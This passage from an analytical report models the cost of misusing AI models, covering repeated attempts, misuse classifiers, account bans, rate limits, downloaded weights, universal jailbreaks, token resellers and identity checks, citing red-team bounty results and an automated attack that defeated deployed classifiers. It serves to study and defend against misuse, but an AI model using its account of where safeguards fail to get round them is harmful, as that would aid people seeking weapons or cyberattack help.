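A provider might not want to set k that low, because detectors also flag honest users. Chen and colleagues tuned their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary queries, or about one in 1,000, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, closing accounts at the first flag would soon remove many honest heavy users. Closing them at the fifth flag would let honest customers make about 5,000 queries on average, but it would also make a misuser's account last five times as long.

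Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, gave flagged queries a separate price. They wrote the attacker's total cost as

Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that draw a flag, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Replacing c_flagged with A/k and dividing by the number of queries gives c₀ + fA/k, which is the top of the hosted formula.

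An attack that needs fewer queries can cost more. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one attack needed 225 queries and drew 172 flags, while another needed 311 queries and drew 79. If an account lasts for seven flags, the first attack uses 25 accounts and the second uses 12. So f depends partly on the attacker, and a provider that measures it on one attack may overestimate the cost of another.

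Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They based this on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, which allowed users to post a thousand or more items but restricted them after a handful of violations. This is an educated guess about social media that may not apply to language models. They also counted seven violations as the loss of an account, although at that point Facebook only stopped the user from posting for a day. Such a penalty delays the attacker, and it costs money only if waiting is expensive.

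### Downloaded weights

A misuser who downloads a model's weights faces no bans and can remove any classifier that comes with the model. The expected cost per answer is

F/n + c′/p′

where F is the one-off cost of setting up and altering the model, n is the number of answers wanted, c′ is the cost of an attempt on private hardware and p′ is the chance that the altered model gives a usable answer.

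If F = $200, c′ = $0.01 and p′ = 0.5 (again invented values), a single answer costs about $200, almost all of it for set-up. For 1,000 answers, the average falls to $0.22, with $0.20 for set-up and $0.02 for attempts.

If a hosted answer costs H, and H is greater than c′/p′, downloading becomes cheaper once n exceeds F/(H − c′/p′). Downloading is cheaper from the first answer if the hosted service has both a classifier and bans (H = $2,010), from the 21st if it has a classifier but no bans, and from the 205th if it has neither. Someone who wants only one answer and can get it from a poorly protected service therefore has little reason to download a model.

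The comparison depends heavily on p′. If the open model is weaker and p′ is 0.001, each answer costs $10 after set-up. If the model cannot do the task at all, the cost is infinite. F also varies, because a misuser who finds a model someone else has already altered avoids most of it.

Hosted access can also have a one-off cost. If a misuser spends $300 finding a universal jailbreak that raises p from 0.01 to 0.5, the hosted cost in the example falls from $2,010 to $40.20 per answer, plus $300/n for the search. Ten answers then cost about $70 each. A provider that discovers the jailbreak can block it, and the misuser then has to pay for another search. A developer cannot block a jailbreak in weights that people have already downloaded.

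### Adding time

A rate cap slows a search even when attempts are cheap. The search time is roughly the number of attempts divided by the total rate cap across all accounts in use at once. If each account can make 100 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days on one account and one day on ten.

Bans can lengthen the search considerably. With f = 0.5 and k = 5, an account lasts for ten attempts on average, so it is banned long before it reaches a cap of 100 a day. The misuser needs about 100 accounts. If they set up accounts one at a time and each takes a day, the search takes about 100 days, and raising the rate cap would barely shorten it.

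An attacker can also substitute time for money, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues calculated that avoiding detection entirely with their most effective attack would take over a year under one version of the defence and cost about $1,500 in query fees under another, compared with about $20 without the defence. Storing the records the defence needed would cost the provider at most $0.14 per user per month.

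On private hardware, the only limit on speed is the hardware. A misuser can rent more of it to finish sooner, usually without paying much more per attempt.

### Single answers and long tasks

Many projects need a series of correct steps, and their cost depends on whether the misuser can repeat a failed step. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model succeeds at each with probability 0.2. If the misuser can retry each step until it works, the task takes 10/0.2 = 50 attempts on average. If all ten steps must succeed in a single run, each run succeeds with probability 0.2^10, so the task takes about 9.8 million runs on average. At one cent per attempt or run, the first case costs $0.50 and the second about $98,000. The second figure is probably too low, because a ten-step run should cost more than a single step.

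Even one chance to check the work greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If the misuser can save progress after the fifth step, each half takes 3,125 runs on average, for a total of 6,250.

Better models help a misuser most when individual steps can't be retried. Raising the success rate per step from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the average number of attempts from 50 to 11 if the misuser can retry each step, and from 9.8 million to about 3 if every step must succeed in a single run. A task far out of reach for one model may therefore be easy for a somewhat better one.

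If a classifier independently stops 90% of the successful answers at each of the ten steps, the misuser needs ten times as many attempts with retries and ten billion times as many without. But some steps in a harmful project may look harmless, and if the classifier acts on only one of the ten, it raises the total with retries from 50 attempts to 95.

A misuser can retry a failed step only if they notice the failure and can undo the damage, which is often easier with software than with a live network or a laboratory procedure. An AI agent that tests its own work can retry some steps without help, which lowers the cost of a long task.

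### The cost of knowing which answer is right

Both formulas hold only if the misuser recognises a usable answer on seeing it. Checking is part of c, but it can cost far more than generating the text. Suppose an expert must spend $2 worth of time reading each output. With downloaded weights and p′ = 0.5, the cost per answer after set-up rises from $0.02 to $4.02. The increase is smaller when most attempts end in refusals, because a program can discard those and leave few outputs for the expert to read.

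An imperfect check can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose p is 0.01 and a check accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Only about one accepted answer in six is right, so a misuser who acts on the first one will usually be acting on a wrong answer. More attempts would produce more accepted answers, but in the same proportion.

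Someone who cannot check answers at all might ask several times and trust the most common one. Erol and colleagues tested this method, called majority voting, on ordinary benchmark questions and found that its small gains in accuracy rarely justified the extra cost. Majority voting also cannot help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

### Why the average cost can be infinite

The formulas use a single value of p, but some requests are much harder than others. The average cost over a set of requests depends on the average of 1/p, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average p. Under the Beta distribution from the previous section, the average of 1/p is

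(α + β − 1) / (α − 1)

when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. Near p = 0 the density is proportional to p^(α−1). Dividing by p gives p^(α−2), and the area under that curve grows without limit as p approaches zero if α ≤ 1. Extremely hard requests are rare, but each takes so many attempts that together they dominate the average.

This is usually the case in the available data. Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, and α was below 1 in ten of them. The Beta distribution passed their statistical tests in nine cases, was marginal in one and failed in two. However, whether the average is infinite depends only on the hardest requests. A theorem by Schaeffer and colleagues implies that the average of 1/p is infinite under any power law with an exponent of 1 or less. If the logarithm of p instead follows a bell curve, as Biroli's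 results suggest, the average is finite but can still be far above the cost of a typical request.

No misuser pays an infinite amount, because people give up or find another way. Erol and colleagues keep their averages finite by letting a human expert take over any problem that a model cannot solve at a lower cost. Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the number of attempts needed to succeed on a chosen share of requests, such as 90%. This number is finite because it excludes the hardest 10%.

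The share of requests that yield a usable answer before the misuser spends a fixed sum, called the budgeted success rate, is often even more useful. The table below applies the invented prices from the hosted example to the earlier set of requests with α = 0.5 and β = 5.

| Controls in place | Success with $20.10 per request | Success with $201 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and bans | 8% | 42% |
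| Bans only | 43% | 79% |
| Classifier only | 85% | 95% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

The four rows differ in their success rates but not in their average cost, which is infinite in all of them. The success rates show that the controls make the most difference to people with small budgets. With $20.10 per request, a misuser can afford about ten attempts where there are bans and 2,010 where there are none. At ten times that budget, the gap in success rates between the first and last rows narrows from 87 percentage points to 56.

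These figures still assume that attempts, including the classifier's decisions, are independent. If a classifier with b = 0.9 always stops the same 90% of requests and never stops the rest, more attempts will not get the blocked requests through, and the other 10% will cost no more than they would without a classifier. Adaptive attacks also break the assumption, but they help the attacker by raising p during the search.

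### Which costs matter as AI gets cheaper

The price of an attempt is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. At those prices, $10 pays for 33 attempts with the earlier model and 25,000 with the later one.

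Estimates of how fast costs fall vary with the task and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier findings that range from a threefold annual fall in the cost of a correct answer on AIME 2024 to a 1,000-fold fall in some token prices. Benchmark questions are much shorter than many real tasks, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of a long attempt.

Even a 13-fold fall in c hardly changes the cost of an answer from a well-protected service. In the hosted example with both controls, the cost falls from $2,010 to about $2,001, because nearly all the money goes on replacing accounts. With a classifier but no bans, it falls from $10 to $0.77. For 1,000 answers from downloaded weights, the cost per answer falls only from $0.22 to about $0.20, because most of it is the set-up cost, F.

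As attempts get cheaper, the cost of hosted misuse depends more on how often attempts are flagged, how many flags lead to a ban and how much a new account costs. The classifier still multiplies the cost of each attempt, but without bans that cost is very small. Cheaper computation does not make human checking cheaper either, unless an AI system can do the checking reliably.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attempt that is too expensive to repeat thousands of times when a capability first appears may be cheap enough within a year or two.

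## How much do misuse classifiers reduce the chance of success?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports tests of Anthropic's misuse classifiers on two sets of attacks. On automatically generated attacks of types absent from the classifiers' training data, the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. On a sample of prompts from human testers, it fell from 14% to 0.5%, but that result came from a prototype that also refused far too many ordinary requests. The classifiers stopped at least 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first set and about 96% in the second. If every decision were independent, a misuser would need at least 17 times as many attempts in the first set and 28 times in the second.

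However, a classifier's decisions about similar requests are correlated. It can block almost every attempt at some requests while doing nothing to stop a misuser who has found a kind of request it misses.

### How classifiers work and what users see

An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's 2025 system used both. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

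Some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that checks them without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Running it on all traffic took a lot of compute, so their final system works in two stages. A probe, which is a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal computations, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because flagging an exchange only triggers a second check.

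Services differ in what they tell a user whose request is blocked. According to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's apps pass a blocked request to an older model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and tell the user which model answered. On the API, a blocked request fails by default, and the response gives the general reason as a category. That information helps honest customers understand what went wrong, but it also lets a misuser's program distinguish blocked attempts from other failures.

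When a classifier flags a request, passing it to an older model limits what a misuser can gain and avoids refusing every borderline request. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers detect those tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8. A flagged request may still get a usable answer, but only if the older model can produce one and does not refuse.

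### Missed misuse and wrongly blocked requests

A classifier scores each exchange, and the provider chooses the score at which it blocks. A stricter setting catches more misuse but blocks more legitimate requests. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human testers would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, for chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial.

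Because serious misuse is rare, a classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.05% of legitimate requests can still make far more wrong blocks than correct ones. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is misuse and the classifier catches 95% of misuse. Out of ten million requests, it correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks about 5,000, so only about one block in 54 is correct.

False positives also mainly affect people who work in the subjects the classifiers cover. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. For Fable 5, Anthropic prioritized catching misuse so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards.

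Better classifiers can ease this trade-off. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that safety classifiers' trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5, while measures of resistance to attack changed little. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on the benchmark.

### What human testers achieved

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the 2025 prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The best tester, across all of their reports, got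 it to answer six questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's.

These results required refusing almost half of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems that refused less than 0.1%. They counted an attack as a high-risk success if it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk successes | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
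|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours. No attack on it answered all eight questions, whereas four attacks on the first system did, after an average of 27 hours' work. The final system is also much cheaper to run. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the first system in the table adds about the same, the final one adds less than 1%.

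There were too few successes to rank the systems with confidence. The success rate per attempt was almost four times as high on the first system as on the final one. But if the two were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of the final system accounting for no more than one of their 14 combined successes. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Finding no universal jailbreak in a reward programme doesn't prove that none exists. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

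In these tests, a high-risk success is a reusable method, and most of the attempts went into searching for one. The success rate per attempt is therefore not an estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt gives a usable answer.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks of a kind that could evade the first system. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. If these were the chances of getting each step of a ten-step project right, the model would complete the project about 5% of the time without an attack and 0.08% of the time with the less damaging attack. A classifier can therefore reduce p as well as block answers, although the reduction varies greatly between attacks.

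### Which models and subjects have classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models. With Fable 5, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on its answers). Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 describes similar safeguards, but users are allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

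OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has classifiers for cybersecurity, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues describe earlier OpenAI systems in which a fast filter identified exchanges on high-risk topics, such as biology, and sent them to a classifier that used more compute.

Classifiers for one subject may offer little protection in another. This is consistent with the model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harms. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that even within a protected subject, models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

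### Does a classifier flatten the success curve?

Two classifiers that block the same average share of answers can leave repeated attempts with different chances of success. The table below uses the earlier set of requests with unequal difficulty (α = 0.5, β = 5) and adds two hypothetical classifiers. One blocks each usable answer with 90% probability, independently of the others. The other blocks every answer to a fixed 90% of requests and none to the rest.

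| Attempts per request | ASR with no classifier | ASR if the classifier stops 90% of answers at random | ASR if it always stops the same 90% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 43% | 8% | 4% |
| 100 | 79% | 42% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 79% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 93% | 10% |

Both classifiers are equally effective against a single attempt. With the random classifier, a misuser can still reach a given success rate but needs about ten times as many attempts. The consistent classifier caps the success rate at 10%, no matter how many attempts the misuser makes.

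Real classifiers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that, for small x, the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^α, and the share whose answers have a chance below x of passing the classifier is proportional to x^γ. If the two chances are unrelated, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts falls roughly as N^(−m) for large N, where m is the smaller of α and γ. The classifier therefore flattens the curve in the long run only if γ is below α, which means that requests it almost always blocks are more common than requests on which the model itself almost always fails. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, cutting the unanswered share to a tenth would take about 10,000 times as many attempts, compared with 100 times without the classifier.

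Hughes and colleagues, who ran the Best-of-N experiment, expected safeguards to change the slope of the curve. No published study appears to have tested this by sending the same requests with and without a deployed classifier over a wide range of N.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repeated attempts gain little. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers. The security news outlet SC Media describes a test in which Anthropic's automated attackers had up to 400 turns to get help with a cyber task and could go back and try again after a block. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, even though most of the tasks were simple. Neither result shows how success changes with the number of attempts.

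Even an output classifier, which sees a new answer each time, is likely to block consistently, because every usable answer to a given request has to contain much of the same information. If the classifier recognises that information once, it will probably recognise it again, and further attempts of the same kind will gain little. The human tests of the 2025 prototype also showed large differences between questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, but only four answered the hardest.

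Combining several classifiers helps less when their errors are correlated. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, and 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

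### A universal jailbreak as a one-off cost

A universal jailbreak spreads the cost of one search over many answers, so the cost per answer is

S/m + h

where S is the cost of finding the jailbreak, m is the number of usable answers it gives before it stops working, and h is the remaining cost of each answer. If the search costs $14,000, its share of the cost is $1,400 per answer when the jailbreak yields ten answers and $14 when it yields 1,000. A classifier that raises S therefore does most to deter people who want only a few answers.

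The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies widely between models. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods on each model. This produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $58 and $278 each. An experienced tester found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini out of only 500 combinations.

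*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested fixed attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. It estimates that finding one with such attacks, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. An attack that adapts to the model's responses might cost less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that testers have found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

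Patching raises the cost per answer of a universal jailbreak by reducing m, the number of answers each jailbreak yields. If the provider patches each $14,000 jailbreak after ten answers, getting 1,000 answers takes 100 searches and costs $1.4 million. This assumes each search costs as much as the first. A misuser who can adapt the old jailbreak may spend far less.

Sharing a jailbreak lets many people use the result of one search, but it also makes the provider more likely to find out about it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers patch the widely circulated ones, so they adapted the underlying methods. The adaptations worked on two models, which suggests that patching a particular prompt often leaves the weakness it exploits in place.

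Providers also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks before misusers do. *GPT 5.5*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a reward programme in which selected researchers can submit universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers argues that developers need better reporting channels for outside researchers, since a provider can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

### How long experts need to find one

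The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak for a model. In its trends report, it compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The jailbreaks worked on 98% of requests for the first model and 89% for the second.

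The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports the newest figure, from May 2026: the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model. The seven-hour result was for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas in 2025, so a similar time for hacking may mean that strong protection has spread to another subject. Because the subjects differ, the shorter time does not mean that safeguards have weakened.

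Some recent models remain far easier to jailbreak than others. For biological misuse, the institute took 30 minutes to jailbreak one provider's model and roughly ten times as long to jailbreak another's. An open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

In a public competition to attack AI agents, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

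The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. At an assumed $150 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,050, or about $1 per answer if the jailbreak yields 1,000 answers. But few people have the necessary skill, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Automated attacks can also find universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had defeated two deployed classifiers, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Defeating each one cost a few hundred dollars and took more than 600,000 queries, sent from accounts exempt from bans.

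## How much do rate limits, account bans and identity checks add to the cost?

An ordinary customer could not have repeated that attack so cheaply. In the invented example from the cost formula, an account lasts for five flags, or ten attempts on average. At that rate, sending 600,000 queries would use up 60,000 accounts and, at $20 each, add $1.2 million to the cost. Rate limits would have added little, because a single account could have sent all the queries within days if it was never banned.

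### The delay from rate limits

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on Start, the lowest standard tier, can send 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2 and receive 100,000 output tokens a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute for the company's lowest paid tier. The table shows how long one account would need on each service if every attempt consisted of a short request and a 1,000-token answer.

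| Attempts | Claude Fable 5.2, Start tier | GPT-6 Astra, Build tier | Cost of the output from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 6 seconds | $5 |
| 10,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes | $500 |
| 600,000 | 4 days 4 hours | 10 hours | $30,000 |

The token caps determine these times. Under the request caps alone, a customer could make 600,000 attempts in two and a half hours on Fable 5.2 and two hours on Astra. Refusals are short, so a search in which most attempts fail would be faster than the times in the table. If the average response is 100 tokens long, 600,000 attempts on Fable 5.2 take ten hours. Established customers also get higher limits. With 1,000-token answers, 600,000 attempts would take 12.5 hours on Anthropic's Scale tier and 40 minutes on OpenAI's Grow tier.

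Fable 5.2's rate limits would let a misuser make the 230 attempts needed at p = 0.01 in less than three minutes. The limits are this loose because they have to suit businesses that serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the service with requests to disrupt it, rather than someone who wants one harmful answer.

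Spending caps can limit resampling much sooner. Anthropic's Start tier allows $500 a month. An attempt that uses 1,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Astra costs five cents, so $500 pays for 10,000 attempts, and 600,000 attempts would take 60 months' allowance. But the attack on the two classifiers cost less than a tenth of a cent per query, so $500 would pay for more than 500,000 of those queries. In July 2026, Google limited customers on its first paid tier to $10 in any ten minutes, with a cap of $250. That allows 200 five-cent attempts every ten minutes and 5,000 before reaching the cap.

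Rate limits matter more when providers also ban accounts, partly because new accounts start with lower limits. Anthropic may put a new customer on an Evaluation tier with limits below the published ones, and describes this as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. Google requires a customer to have paid $1,000 and waited 30 days after the first payment to reach its third paid tier. A misuser who loses an established account therefore also loses its higher limits, and may need weeks to regain them on a new account.

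A rate limit also restricts how much a misuser can do before the provider reacts. If the provider takes a day to review a flagged account, a misuser who can make 100 attempts a minute can make 144,000 before the review is done, compared with 100 under a cap of 100 a day.

### How flags add up

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has weak evidence, because a student, a novelist and a poisoner might all ask the same question about a toxin. A provider that records flags can let a single doubtful request pass and act only when one customer collects many flags.

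The next table shows how likely each of four kinds of customer is to lose their account within 100 requests, depending on how many flags the provider allows. The flag rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that flags are independent.

| Customer | Share of requests flagged | Banned at first flag | Banned at fifth flag | Banned at tenth flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0.1% | 10% | About 1 in 14 million | Almost 0% |
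| Researcher in a sensitive subject | 5% | 99% | 56% | 3% |
| Misuser who seldom draws a flag | 10% | Almost 100% | 98% | 55% |
| Misuser who often draws a flag | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Banning an account only at its fifth flag spares nearly every ordinary customer and still catches 98% of misusers when the detector misses nine in ten of their attempts. Bans can therefore work even if the detector is quite poor at judging single requests. Researchers are harder to protect, because honest work on a sensitive subject is flagged repeatedly.

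Providers publish little about how they count the signals that lead to a ban. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) quotes a ban notice that referred to "a large number of signals" that automated systems had found and staff had then reviewed. The user who shared the notice said it came from Anthropic, but nobody has confirmed that it is genuine. If it is, the company combines a count of automated signals with human review.

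Counting per account fails when one person or organisation has many accounts, since each may stay below the threshold. Providers therefore look for accounts that belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes groups of accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In its example, a single prompt asking the model to act as a careful data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, reveal an attempt to copy the model.

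Linking also exposes campaigns in which no single message breaks a rule. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts on August 25, 2026, and traced it to Russia. The operators had used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the website of a fake Israeli think tank. There would have been little reason for a classifier to block any one of those posts on its own.

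Linked bans can greatly raise the cost of misuse. In the hosted example, where a usable answer costs $2,010, suppose the misuser runs 20 accounts at once and the provider closes all of them when they reach five flags in total. Each flag then costs the misuser 20 times as much in lost accounts, and the cost per answer rises to $40,010. If the misuser uses one account at a time, and the provider recognises each new account as theirs and closes it at its first flag, the cost is $10,010.

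### Organisations that outlast bans

The best evidence that bans can fail comes from the same Anthropic announcement, published in February 2026. Anthropic said that the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had each run a campaign to train their own models on Claude's answers. Together they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

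The developers bought access through commercial proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

Bans seem to have added little to the cost, since accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If an account had cost $20, as in the invented example, replacing all 24,000 would have cost $480,000, or three cents per exchange. A company that wants to train a competing model can easily justify that expense. The Moonshot campaign used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

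A lone misuser's accounts would probably not last that long. Most of the developers' requests looked harmless individually, whereas someone who repeatedly asks for help with a weapon may have every second attempt flagged. If each account had lasted only ten attempts, the 16 million exchanges would have required 1.6 million accounts. The campaigns therefore show that an organisation can replace thousands of accounts, but they provide little evidence of how quickly a provider closes an account whose individual requests are suspicious.

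A lone misuser, however, needs far fewer attempts. The hosted example takes 1,000 attempts and 100 accounts per answer, and 100 accounts is less than 1% of the number that the proxy service ran at once. Even 100 accounts are difficult for one person to get without the provider linking them. Anthropic now has tools to detect coordinated activity and shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so a misuser caught by one provider may find it harder to start again with another.

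### Buying access from a reseller

Someone who can't keep an account can pay to use someone else's. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, Lawfare, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad.

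Resold access can be much cheaper than the official service. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that developers in China can buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The ten cheapest services that Lenhard tracked had median discounts of 94% to 98%. These are advertised prices, and buyers may not get the model named in the advertisement.

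Most of this trade serves people who want ordinary help from models they can't buy directly. But the security company Okta found similar offers for Claude and ChatGPT in criminal markets, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. A lone misuser can therefore buy a share of someone else's accounts without building a network.

When a misuser buys access through a reseller, a ban falls on the reseller's account. The reseller's other customers may lose service for a while, but the misuser loses nothing directly. The ban term in the cost formula therefore shrinks to the share of the losses that the reseller passes on in its prices. Resellers have good reason to drop customers whose requests keep getting accounts closed, but no published figures show how often they do.

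The buyer also has to trust the reseller to supply the model it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests to an official model but do not disclose how. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and they tested three popular ones. For each of 24 combinations of service and model, they sent chosen questions and compared the answers with those typical of different models. Eleven of the 24 failed this fingerprint test, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

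A failed fingerprint test is strong evidence of a substitution but not proof, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. Still, the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by the three services answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the official version answered 84% correctly.

If accuracy on a harmful task fell by the same proportion, a misuser would need about 2.3 times as many attempts per usable answer, and a 95% discount would more than make up for that. The discount would not be enough for a ten-step task in which every step must succeed in a single run, because the number of runs needed would rise about 3,600-fold. A buyer who can't judge the answers would also be relying on a weaker model without knowing it.

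Safety behaviour was just as unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues measured harmfulness scores that ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high. So a substitute may refuse less often than the model it replaces, but give less useful answers.

Resellers create other risks for a misuser. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the operator of one criminal service can read every customer's prompts. Buyers therefore give up the privacy they would have with downloaded weights. Some services also shut down, as four of the 17 shadow APIs had by the time Zhang and colleagues published their study.

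### What an identity check adds

An identity check makes a replacement account harder to get. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It does not accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

In the hosted example, if such a check raised the price of an account from $20 to $500, a usable answer would cost $50,010 instead of $2,010. Price may be the wrong measure for someone who will use only their own passport, because they may have just one account to lose. If that account lasts for ten attempts and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a usable answer, the overall chance of success is about 1%.

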